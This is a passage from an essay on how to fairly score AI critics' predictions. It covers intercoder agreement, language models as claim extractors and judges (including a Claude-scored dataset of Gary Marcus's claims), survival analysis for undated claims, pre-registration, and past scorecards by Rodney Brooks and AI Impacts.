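Hiding the outcomes from coders is difficult, because anyone who follows AI knows roughly what agents can do. The scorer could recruit coders who don't follow AI, or at least have the coders finish the list of claims before anyone looks up whether a claim came true. A different pair of people can then judge the claims.

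Suppose two coders each read 200 statements and decide which ones to count:

| | B counts it | B leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counts it | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| A leaves it out | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 statements, or 80%, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. Each coder counts 70% of the statements. If their choices were unrelated, they would both count a statement 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both leave it out 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

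κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It depends heavily on how common each category is. If both coders had counted 170 of the statements, both had left out 10, and each had counted 10 that the other left out, they would have agreed 90% of the time but kappa would be only 0.44. A scorer should therefore publish the whole table.

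The 40 disputed statements also show how much the score depends on the coders' judgment. If 54 of the 120 claims that both coders counted are refuted, the refuted share is 45%. If only 10 of the disputed statements are refuted, including all 40 lowers the share to 64 out of 160, or 40%. Reporting both figures is more useful than having the coders argue until they agree, since another pair might resolve the same disagreements differently.

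High agreement doesn't mean the coders are right. Two people who dislike a critic may both read an ambiguous sentence in the least charitable way, and two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Using language models to extract and judge claims

Language models can go through hundreds of posts in an afternoon, which makes it practical to score everything a critic has written. But they can make mistakes in both extracting and judging claims.

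*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), by Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research, describes Claimify, a method for extracting claims from text. A language model first filters out sentences that contain nothing checkable. It then uses the context to resolve ambiguous wording and splits each remaining sentence into claims that make sense on their own. If the context doesn't settle a sentence's meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from it. In the paper's tests, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the original sentence.

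This kind of test would catch the Redditor's mistake, because "OpenAI will collapse" doesn't follow from "OpenAI will collapse or raise more money". But it doesn't show how many claims the method missed. Claimify is also meant to check text written by language models, which is usually plainer than an angry newsletter. A 1% error rate would mean only 20 wrong claims in a set of 2,000 extracted claims, but sarcasm and exaggeration would probably produce more. Skipping ambiguous sentences also removes more of a vague critic's record than a precise critic's.

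Luu's experience suggests that a chatbot's errors may not be random. Luu checked the posts behind ChatGPT's list of Zitron's predictions and found that ChatGPT had sometimes misread them. In most of these cases, the prediction ChatGPT described would have been wrong, so a scorer who trusted the list would have marked Zitron down for predictions he hadn't made. Luu also misread a prediction, taking it to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5, and corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out.

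Judging claims seems less reliable than extracting them. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 claims were true or false. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so correcting for chance as kappa does gives a score of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 60%. ChatGPT also gave different answers when asked the same question in the same words, and for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times in ten attempts.

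Models also disagree with one another. Lenz, a fact-checking company, gave five of them the same 1,000 claims from its users and made each choose a verdict on a scale from true to false. Two versions of Google's Gemini agreed on 75% of the claims, more than any other pair, and three pairs agreed on only 53%. Some models chose "true" or "false" almost every time, while others often chose something in between. So the choice of model could change a critic's score even if the list of claims stayed the same.

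### 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

The largest collection of one AI skeptic's claims that we know of relies on language models both to extract the claims and to score them. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, describes extracting 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Davegoldblatt considers Marcus the most prolific AI skeptic on the internet, which made him a natural choice. Two language models scored the claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026, and no human checked the verdicts. The main result was that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms.

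Using every post avoids the problem of selecting memorable quotations, since nobody chose the posts for how the claims turned out. But "testable claim" is a broad category. Each record gives the date, the claim, its type, its target, a status such as "supported", and a time horizon if there is one. Hacker News commenters quoted some of the records in a discussion that Frontpage reproduces. One claim, labelled "descriptive", is that Level 2 self-driving systems, which need a human driver to supervise them, are nowhere close to handling real-world complexity. Another, labelled "causal", is that Tesla's product names mislead customers about what the cars can do, "potentially causing accidents and deaths". Neither is a forecast or has a time horizon. The Tesla claim also combines two claims, one about customers and one about accidents, and the word "potentially" makes the second very hard to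 refute.

The commenter who quoted these two claims asked why the dataset marked them as supported. Davegoldblatt pointed to federal investigations of Tesla crashes, but admitted that the dataset doesn't include this evidence. Claude had judged all 2,218 claims, and the dataset kept its verdicts but not its reasons or sources, so readers who want to check a verdict have to do the research themselves.

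ChatGPT provided a second opinion using a different list and method. It worked with 164 themes and looked for evidence in AI companies' own documents. The same commenter objected that such documents are unlikely to confirm criticism of the companies that wrote them. Davegoldblatt replied that ChatGPT's results were only a conservative cross-check and that the published figures came from Claude. The two models agreed about groups of claims such as security weaknesses and the AI bubble, but disagreed on what davegoldblatt called edge cases. Their agreement is reassuring about the broad pattern, but nobody can calculate kappa from it because the models didn't give verdicts on the same claims.

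In the same discussion, davegoldblatt reported that Claude marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Davegoldblatt argued that such totals are informative even if individual verdicts are arguable, but that depends on the kind of errors Claude made. If it misjudged 20% of the supported claims and 20% of the others, the true share of supported hallucination claims would be about 62%. If it marked every supported claim correctly but also marked 30% of the others as supported, the true share would be only 39%. Counting more claims wouldn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

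Davegoldblatt called circularity the method's real weakness, since a language model was scoring claims about language models, and he had no clean answer to it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is about using models to evaluate other systems, also lists circularity among the patterns that can lead to invalid conclusions. We can't tell which way it biased Marcus's score, because Claude may have learned from Marcus's own posts, from the many replies to them, or from company announcements that contradict him. If Marcus is right that language models are unreliable, we should also put less trust in the verdicts that support him, since a language model produced them.

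Huidrom and Belz (2025) note in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* that models' ratings often closely match human ones, but not always, and that the reasons are unclear. We therefore need to compare a model's ratings with human ones to know whether it is a reliable judge in a particular case. Davegoldblatt asked readers to report any verdicts that looked wrong, but people mostly report the verdicts that annoy them, so this would produce another selected list. A better check would be for two people to judge 100 randomly chosen claims without seeing Claude's answers. That would estimate the share of Claude's verdicts that are wrong to within about ten percentage points.

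### Safe claims and the wall

Commenters' most common objection was that many of the claims are too safe to mean much, which even perfect verdicts wouldn't fix. One commenter found "supported" claims such as that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another pointed out that even the biggest AI enthusiasts agree that language models hallucinate. Someone who gets 90 obvious claims right and 10 surprising ones wrong still scores 90%.

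A third commenter thought an overall percentage was the wrong approach and Marcus's mistake in saying that deep learning was hitting a wall was what mattered. Davegoldblatt largely agreed and called the overall accuracy "a distraction". The evidence was strongest against this family of claims, and Marcus made them more often as the contradictions accumulated.

Making safer claims could also explain an apparent improvement in accuracy. One commenter said the data show Marcus becoming more accurate each year. Another replied that Marcus had learned to criticize language models only where there was a consensus. To test this, coders could rate how many experts would have disagreed with each claim at the time, and the scorer could then compare years using only the disputed claims.

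But whether the claim about the wall was wrong depends on how a scorer extracts it. The title of Marcus's 2022 article, *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, is one broad claim. In a 2025 Fortune essay, Marcus described the article's central passage as an argument about scaling, the idea that models will keep improving as companies make them bigger and train them on more data. In another post, he conceded that he hadn't anticipated in the article how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. He still thought he had been right that pure language models would slow down and keep struggling with reasoning and hallucinations, and that AI would need a neurosymbolic approach, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

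A critic can therefore take one refuted claim from the title, while Marcus takes three successful ones from the text and treats Deep Research as something he left out. The neurosymbolic claim is also disputed. One commenter argued that today's agents are already neurosymbolic because they combine a language model with ordinary software, so Marcus has what he asked for. If so, the agents' success supports that part of his article, even though his critics count it against the title. We would have coders extract the claims from the 2022 text without seeing either side's summary.

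We know of no reply by Marcus to the dataset. Earlier, when the economist Tyler Cowen called him "always wrong", Marcus answered in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling had run out as he had predicted, that there was still no GPT-5, and that all 25 of his predictions for 2025 seemed to be on track. This answer mixes forecasts with a description that was true only until OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year. The predictions he called "on track" were still open, so it was too early to count them as successes or failures.

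### Comparing Marcus with Zitron

These two projects aren't enough to conclude that Marcus is a much better forecaster than Zitron. Luu reviewed Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen, after coming across the Reddit post that attacked Zitron's predictions, so the choice wasn't independent of Zitron's record. Davegoldblatt seems to have chosen Marcus because Marcus is so prolific. The two projects also found and judged their claims differently.

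| | Marcus dataset | Zitron review |
|---|---|---|
| Source of claims | 474 posts | ChatGPT's list of predictions and the posts it linked to |
| Descriptions of the present | Included | Left out |
| Safe claims | Many included | Tautologies removed |
| Judge | Claude, with ChatGPT as a cross-check | Luu, with ChatGPT and Claude checking the finished post |
| Overall result | More right than wrong | Wrong on roughly everything |

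These differences can make the same person look mostly right or mostly wrong. Imagine a skeptic who has made 100 statements. Sixty are accurate descriptions of what current models get wrong, 10 are tautologies, and 30 are forecasts, of which 27 failed. Rules like those of the Marcus dataset count all 100 statements, so the skeptic is right 73% of the time. Rules like Luu's count only the forecasts, so the skeptic is right 10% of the time.

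Luu also judged Zitron's reasoning and thought it was about average for the futurists in the 2022 review. The Marcus dataset doesn't include ratings of reasoning. Comparing Zitron with the futurists is easier to defend than comparing him with Marcus, because Luu had read both Zitron and the futurists and judged them to a similar standard. But the futurists' claims came from whole books, while Zitron's came from a chatbot's list.

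We know of no reply by Zitron to the review. Luu quotes a Reddit comment in which Zitron said that his work is thorough. He could test this by checking the extraction, since he knows best what he meant. A speaker's corrections can be self-serving, but asking for them before the judging starts is useful because the speaker can then object to a paraphrase without also disputing a verdict.

To compare the two men fairly, a scorer could draw the same number of posts at random from each newsletter, covering the same months. The same two coders would extract the forecasts with the names removed, although Zitron's swearing would probably still identify him.

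## Claims with no deadline and claims not yet due

Many of the forecasts that coders agree to include won't have a final verdict on the scoring day, because their deadlines are in the future or they have no deadline at all. Dropping these and scoring only the rest usually makes skeptics look worse than they are and optimists look better.

An undated claim can only ever turn out one way. "Agents will never file a tax return" becomes false on the day an agent files one, but we could never declare it true. "Agents will file tax returns some day" can be confirmed by a single success but never refuted, however many attempts fail.

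Suppose a skeptic predicts, for each of 100 tasks, that AI agents will never do it, while an optimist predicts that they will some day. Agents have done 40 of the tasks so far. If we score only the settled claims, the skeptic is wrong about all 40 and the optimist is right about all 40. Their scores would be the same, 0% and 100%, if agents had done only two of the tasks.

Luu scored only settled predictions in the review of Zitron, which excluded Zitron's statement that progress towards artificial general intelligence will never happen. It also excluded a forecast that a company would have to add subscriptions, because the forecast had no date and Zitron could always say it would happen later. Skeptics make "some day" forecasts too, and the asymmetry helps them there. Some of Zitron's defenders say he is early, not wrong. That could defend an undated forecast that a company will collapse,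 but not a forecast that models won't improve, since they already have.

Luu's rule therefore works against Zitron on his undated claims about what AI can't do. It can't explain his failed dated forecasts, such as the one about Gemini's users, which had proved wrong by its deadline.

### Three ways to calculate the refuted share

Suppose the scorer in the invented example draws 200 of the 2,000 claims at random and finds the following.

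| Type of claim | Refuted | Held | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 48 | 0 | 72 | 120 |
| Deadline passed | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Deadline still to come | 12 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| All | 80 | 30 | 90 | 200 |

If the scorer counts only settled claims, 80 of 110 (73%) are refuted. This percentage is a poor measure of how often the critics are wrong. All 60 settled claims in the first and last rows are refuted, because a claim with no deadline, or with one in the future, can so far be settled only by being refuted.

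If the scorer counts every claim, 80 of 200 are refuted, or 40%. This figure can only rise, and it would reach 85% if all 90 open claims eventually proved false. It measures the share of claims known to be wrong today, not the share that will turn out to be wrong.

Among the claims whose deadline has passed, 20 of 50 are refuted, which is also 40%, though the match with the previous figure is a coincidence of the example. This figure is final, and it is the only one of the three that measures how often the critics' forecasts failed on their own terms. But it covers a quarter of the sample, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and it doesn't apply to claims without deadlines.

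"Held" also has a narrow meaning, since a "cannot" claim can reach its deadline without being disproved just because nobody tried the task. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that performance on some tasks had improved less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried.

### Claims that fail before their deadline

The 12 claims that have already been refuted, but whose deadlines are still to come, are best left out, even though nobody doubts that they are false. Adding them to the 50 claims past their deadline gives 32 of 62, or 52%, but that figure excludes 18 open claims with similar deadlines only because nobody has refuted them yet.

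Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied this effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its scheduled date. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points in time, each time using only the outcomes known by then. The forecasts looked too low at every point except the last, when all the scheduled dates had passed. The earlier checks were biased because events that happen early enter the data before those that don't happen.

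The same bias appeared in real forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Lehmann collected all 2,018 yes-or-no questions with a known outcome as of August 2024. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. The question was in the data because they did; otherwise it would still have been open and left out. Only 35 questions would still have been open if the event had not happened, yet including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect would be much larger on a scorecard of "cannot" claims, where most of the refuted claims may have no deadline or one in the future.

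Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the forecasts whose scheduled date has passed and drop the others, whatever happened to them. This removes the bias, but it leaves mostly short-range forecasts, especially when the collection is young. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site that could be scored on forecasts made five years before the outcome. Most of our 50 claims probably also had short deadlines, within a year or two. Agents had little time to refute them, so critics who make longer forecasts might do worse.

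Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year. For example, a critic might say there is a 10% chance that agents will file tax returns by the end of 2026 and a 25% chance that they will by the end of 2027. We could then score part of the forecast every year. Few critics write this way, so the method is more useful for planning new forecasts than for scoring old newsletters.

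Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI development would happen. Seven had been settled, and six of those developments came earlier than the forecasters' median date. Someone who looked only at these seven would conclude that AI was progressing faster than expected, but including the questions that were still open could change that conclusion.

Dillon then asked how many of all 41 developments the forecasters had expected by that time. They had given five developments at least a 75% chance, and two of those happened. One of the two given a 50% to 75% chance happened, as did one of the four given 25% to 50% and three of the 30 given less than 25%. By our arithmetic, these ranges imply that between 6 and 16 developments should have happened. Seven did, near the bottom of that range, so progress was, if anything, slower than the forecasters expected.

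Dillon considered this weak evidence, partly because one of the open questions should perhaps have counted as settled. The questions also predate language-model agents, so we can't use them to judge the current pace of progress. Many were also overdue. Their author told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. A scorer should therefore look for evidence on every claim before marking it as open.

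### Claims of different ages

The 120 undated claims have no deadlines to wait for, but we can still measure how many of them agents refute within a given time, such as three years. The raw share of 40% doesn't measure this, because some of the claims are too new to have been tested for that long.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least two years, but not how much longer the patient will live. Statisticians call this censoring. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains for cancer studies. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that the "death" in this method can be any event that either happens or doesn't. Here, the event is the refutation of a claim.

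Suppose the critics made 62 of the undated claims three years before the scoring day, 38 two years before and 20 one year before. We align the claims by age instead of calendar date. For each year of age, we count how many claims were still unrefuted and under observation at the start of that year, and how many of those were refuted by its end.

| Year after the claim | Under observation at the start | Refuted during the year | Share surviving the year | Share surviving since the start |
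|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

After the first year, 96 claims are unrefuted, but 16 of them are only a year old, so we have no second year of data for them. We drop those 16 from the calculation, which leaves 80 claims for the next row. We drop another 24 after the second year for the same reason. Each claim counts for as long as we have been able to observe it.

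If *n* claims are under observation at the start of a year and *d* of them are refuted during it, the share that survives the year is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares gives the overall survival:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

About 49% of undated claims are therefore refuted within three years, compared with the raw 40%. We can check this against the 62 oldest claims, which we have observed for the full three years. Of these, 30 (48%) were refuted. The raw figure is lower because it also includes the middle group, in which 14 of 38 claims were refuted, and the newest group, in which only 4 of 20 were.

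The estimate matters most when we compare people who spoke at different times. If 20% of the remaining claims are refuted each year, a critic whose claims are all three years old will have 49% refuted, and one whose claims are all a year old will have 20% refuted. The newer critic looks more accurate, even though both critics' claims are refuted at the same yearly rate. Clark and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial in which simple percentages obscure a difference in timing. In the trial, 81% of patients who received only radiotherapy relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also received chemotherapy. The median time before relapse was 232 days in the radiotherapy group and 402 days in the other, a larger difference than the percentages suggest.

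The 49% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if we treat the claims as independent. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the third year, when only 40 claims are left. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of a survival curve is often too uncertain to interpret, and suggest ending the graph earlier. We would also not extend the curve to ten years by assuming that 20% of the remaining claims fail each year. Agents probably do the easy tasks first, so the claims that survive longest will tend to be about harder ones.

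### When newer claims differ from older ones

The calculation assumes the newest claims will fail at the same rate in their second and third years as the older ones did. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* lists this among the main assumptions of a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which is biased unless patients who join a study late are as likely to survive as those who join early.

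Fast progress in AI could easily break the assumption that new claims fail at the same rate as old ones. A claim from 2023 was tested in its first year against the agents of 2023 and 2024, while a claim from 2025 is tested against much better ones from the start. If 40% of new claims fail each year instead of 20%, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% will survive three years, so 78% will be refuted. The 49% estimate would then be right for past claims but far too low for claims that critics are making now.

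Critics can also change what they say. Someone who has watched an agent book a flight will name a harder task next time, so newer claims may last longer than older ones. We don't know which effect is stronger for real claims, but a scorer can look for both by comparing the share of each year's claims refuted by the same age. In the example, 19% of the oldest claims were refuted in their first year, 21% of the middle group and 20% of the newest, so combining them looks reasonable. If the figures had been 10%, 20% and 40%, we would report each year's claims separately.

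Adding the dated claims to the calculation and removing each one when its deadline passes would cause a different bias. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that survival analysis assumes patients who leave a study have the same future risk as those who stay. A critic who writes "not before the end of next year" may have chosen that date because AI looks likely to manage the task soon afterwards. The claims removed at their deadline would then have a higher risk of refutation than those that remain, and the estimated refuted share would be too low.

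### Whether open claims deserve credit

Some readers will object that counting open claims rewards people for saying "never". Suppose 40 of a critic's 50 dated claims were refuted and 10 held, so the refuted share is 80%. The critic then adds 150 claims such as "no agent will ever run a hospital". None has been refuted, so the refuted share falls to 20%, although the critic's judgment hasn't improved.

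Reporting a single percentage of all claims does have this weakness, but dropping the open claims would bring back the bias against skeptics. We think the scorer should keep them and count them separately as open. The critic's record is then 20% refuted, 5% held and 75% open, which shows that only 10 of the 200 claims have survived a deadline. The scorer should also report that 80% of the dated claims were refuted, a figure that doesn't change when the critic adds "never" claims.

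Another option is to leave out all undated claims, including the refuted ones. This is fair to the critics because it doesn't depend on how the claims turned out. In our sample, it leaves 80 claims, 32 of them refuted. But it discards more than half the sample, and a critic could avoid being scored by not giving dates. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated statements over time, though we can't tell whether he did so to avoid being proved wrong.

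An old "never" claim deserves some credit. Anyone who says that agents will never do a task is also saying that they won't do it within three years, so a claim that still holds after three years was right about that much. Of the 62 oldest undated claims in our example, 32 passed this test. We can't mark an optimist wrong in the same way, because "some day" doesn't imply "within three years". The scorecard should list an optimist's claims that are still open after three years as open and give their age.

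A scorecard should therefore show how many claims are refuted, held and open, with separate rows for claims that have no deadline, a past deadline or a future one. For the whole sample, that is 40% refuted, 15% held and 45% open. Medical researchers have looked for ways to present similar information. Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, surveyed 1,174 people about designs meant to show more clearly what state patients are in over time and how uncertain the estimates are. A scorer who publishes a survival curve for undated claims should at least print, beneath each year, the number of claims still under observation. In our example, readers could then see that the last point depends on 40 claims, not 120.

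## Fixing the list of claims before the outcomes are known

For the same 200 claims, the refuted share was 73% counting only settled claims and 40% counting all of them. A scorer who sees both figures before choosing between them will be tempted to publish the one they expected. Pre-registration removes that temptation because the scorer has to choose which claims to count before seeing either figure.

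A scorer can register the claims themselves, by writing down today what people say agents won't do before 2028 and then waiting. The outcomes can't influence which claims the scorer picks, because nobody knows them yet. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* (2026) describes a ranking of this kind by a Mexican university lab. Each predictor must give a probability between 5% and 95%, an exact deadline and the test that will settle the prediction. The lab planned to register the method with the Center for Open Science, which runs a public registry for research plans.

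Alternatively, a scorer can register the rules for finding and sampling old claims before anyone checks whether they came true. This takes months instead of years, and it covers claims that critics made without expecting anyone to score them. But it protects less against biased selection, because anyone who follows AI already knows some of the outcomes.

### What registering the rules can't prevent

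In the invented example, one critic made 500 of the 2,000 claims and got 400 of them wrong. Suppose the registrar, who writes the rules, remembers those failures. A rule that covers "critics with a newsletter" might include that critic and lead to a refuted share of 40%, while a rule that covers "critics who have published research on agents" might exclude the critic and lead to 27%. Both rules look neutral, but if the registrar's choice between them is biased, a perfect random draw will reproduce that bias, even if every later step is honest. The registrar can introduce the same bias by starting the period a week before a notorious blunder, or by choosing a search string that contains the blunder's exact wording.

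No registry can detect this, but a scorer can limit it. The names can come from a list that someone else compiled before the critics made the claims. The scorer can also write down the failures they already know about, and later report the score with and without the people responsible for them. In the example, readers would see 40% next to 27% and could judge how much one name mattered. Making all of a scorer's registrations public under the same name also helps, because otherwise someone could register ten sets of rules and publish only the most embarrassing result.

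### A registration for the 2,000 claims

For the invented example, the scorer could publish the following registration in November 2026, before starting the search.

| Item | What the registration says |
|---|---|
| People | Everyone who spoke at a named conference in 2022 and made at least one "cannot" claim about agents in the period below (40 people) |
| Sources | Their newsletters, papers, social media posts, recorded talks and interviews, including archived copies of deleted pages |
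| Dates | January 1, 2023 to December 31, 2025 |
| Extraction rule | One claim per task, with its conditions attached; repeats with the same deadline count once; two coders work separately, and a claim enters the list if both count it |
| Final list | The coders number the claims and deposit the list on January 15, 2027 |
| Random seed | The winning numbers of the first national lottery draw after January 22, 2027 |
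| Sample size | 200 claims, the first 200 after a computer shuffles the list |
| Scoring day | March 31, 2027; evidence that appears later doesn't count |
| Scorers | Two people who extracted no claims and who judge separately; a third settles disagreements |
| Verdicts | "Refuted" requires a public demonstration that an outsider can check |
| Denominator | All 200 claims, with refuted, held and open shown separately; a second figure covers only claims past their deadline |
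| Changes | A public log with dates; the original text stays online |
| Publication | All verdicts by June 30, 2027, whatever they show |

A random seed is a number that determines how a program shuffles a list. The same seed and the same list always give the same order, so anyone can reproduce the sample. But a scorer who picks the seed can try 20 of them and keep the sample with the most failures, which would typically show about 46% of claims refuted instead of 40%. Using lottery numbers as the seed prevents this because nobody can choose them. The coders have to finish the list before the lottery draw, since adding even one claim afterwards could change the whole order.

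A scorer who does not want the critics to see the list early can publish a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one letter in the file changes the code, so readers can later confirm that the list is the original.

Most projects have to depart from their plan somewhere. Suppose the scorers discover that six of the 200 claims are about chatbots and shouldn't be on the list. If all six are refuted, dropping them lowers the refuted share from 40% to 38%. The scorers should report both figures and log the date, the reason and whether anyone had already judged the six. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) registered a sample of 210 psychology studies for *Preregistration in practice* and ended up with 193. The text gives reasons for 15 of the 17 missing studies, including 12 dropped because a database they needed didn't cover the journals. That is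 better than most papers manage, but a log should account for every missing item.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication, which required researchers to declare the main outcome.

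Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to measure many things and present whichever came out best as the main result. To see whether this could explain the difference, they checked the other outcomes the later trials had measured. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as their main results, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a benefit, close to the 57% that did before 2000.

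Other things changed around 2000 too. The share of trials using a placebo barely moved (60% before, 64% after), so comparisons with effective older drugs, which are harder to beat, don't seem to explain the drop in positive results. Companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to rule out, since approvals of heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. And because every early trial was unregistered and every late one registered, we can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Many trials also registered late. By our count, 18 of the 25 had started before 2000, so some probably declared their main outcome after they had begun collecting data.

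Psychologists have tried a stricter format called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology studies. Of the ordinary studies, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But they found the ordinary studies by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis" and didn't match them to the registered reports by topic. Researchers may also choose the new format for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the rate even if the format didn't make research more honest.

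Van den Akker and colleagues paired each of the 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year on a related topic, and left out registered reports. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, but found no such difference. The preregistered studies had larger samples. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered.

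A likely explanation is that ordinary preregistration still lets researchers leave a disappointing study unpublished. Every study in the matched comparison had been published in a journal that may have preferred positive results. A scorecard has the same weakness, because someone who registers a review of a famous skeptic's claims and finds that an unremarkable share were refuted has little reason to write it up. The promise to publish therefore matters as much as the sampling rules, and it is stronger if a journal or website has agreed in advance to post the verdicts.

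### Rodney Brooks's predictions from 2018

Brooks published his list on January 1, 2018, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. He chose the predictions himself, several in response to announcements by the head of SpaceX, and has kept their original wording. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

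Keeping the list public has made it hard for Brooks to forget his misses. He had expected that by 2025 companies would deploy a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. He marked this as too optimistic because language models still lacked the kind of lasting memory he had in mind.

Brooks still had discretion over the verdicts. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. They did become the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge would probably mark the prediction as open. In January 2025 Brooks also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what people had been promising. There is a good argument for using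 it for driverless taxis that rely on remote staff, but he added it seven years into the project, when he could see which predictions needed it.

Brooks also listed only what he felt able to predict. He nearly included a date by which bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. Leaving it out was sensible and probably improved his record.

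In the summer of 2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates, which left 19 open. In six of them, he had predicted that something wouldn't happen before 2027 or 2028. One was that no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He declared it correct because nobody had convincingly demonstrated a robot that could do even one of those tasks. The seventh was that frequent tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026, which he conceded was too optimistic.

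He is very likely right about the robots. But a scorer who closes a claim 18 months before its deadline is forecasting the outcome, and should wait for the deadline unless the registration says otherwise.

In 2025 Brooks made five further predictions for the decade to 2036, and some are too vague to score even though their wording is fixed. For example, the prediction that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" includes no way to measure dexterity.

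### The task list from 2016

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts started with a list of tasks and asked machine learning researchers when each would be feasible. The list included writing a top-forty hit and translating a text in a newly discovered language. Each researcher received a random subset of the questions, so they couldn't pick the tasks they felt surest about. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others were given the years and asked for the chances.

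Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the 32 narrow tasks. The experts' median answers implied that about 9 would be done by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were. Progress was faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

The experts' Brier score was 0.19. Giving every task a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and multiplying or dividing all the experts' dates by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26 or 0.27. But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. Much of the experts' success therefore came from judging the overall pace correctly, and judging which tasks would come first seems to have improved their score only somewhat. Another online copy of Levermore's post gives the experts 0.21, which would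 remove even that improvement. On the other hand, when Levermore randomly shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, though this was only one shuffle.

The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition includes tasks that nobody bothers to try, but outsiders can't check what a lab could have done. Levermore therefore counted only public achievements, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number of feasible tasks.

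Readers disputed the verdict on writing an essay that would earn a high mark. One commenter on LessWrong gave a sample essay by GPT-3.5 a 5 or perhaps a 6, which wasn't quite high enough. Levermore thought the newer GPT-4 would pass but didn't change the verdict, partly because that would have broken the post's criteria. That was the right decision, since a scorer who extends the cutoff for one task should extend it for all 32.

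Fixing the questions in advance didn't make the answers consistent. When the survey asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty hit, the median answer was 10. When it asked how likely this was within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. Scores based on only one wording would reflect that wording as well as the experts' skill. The ten-year answers came due in 2026, so someone could now check which wording produced better forecasts.

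### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

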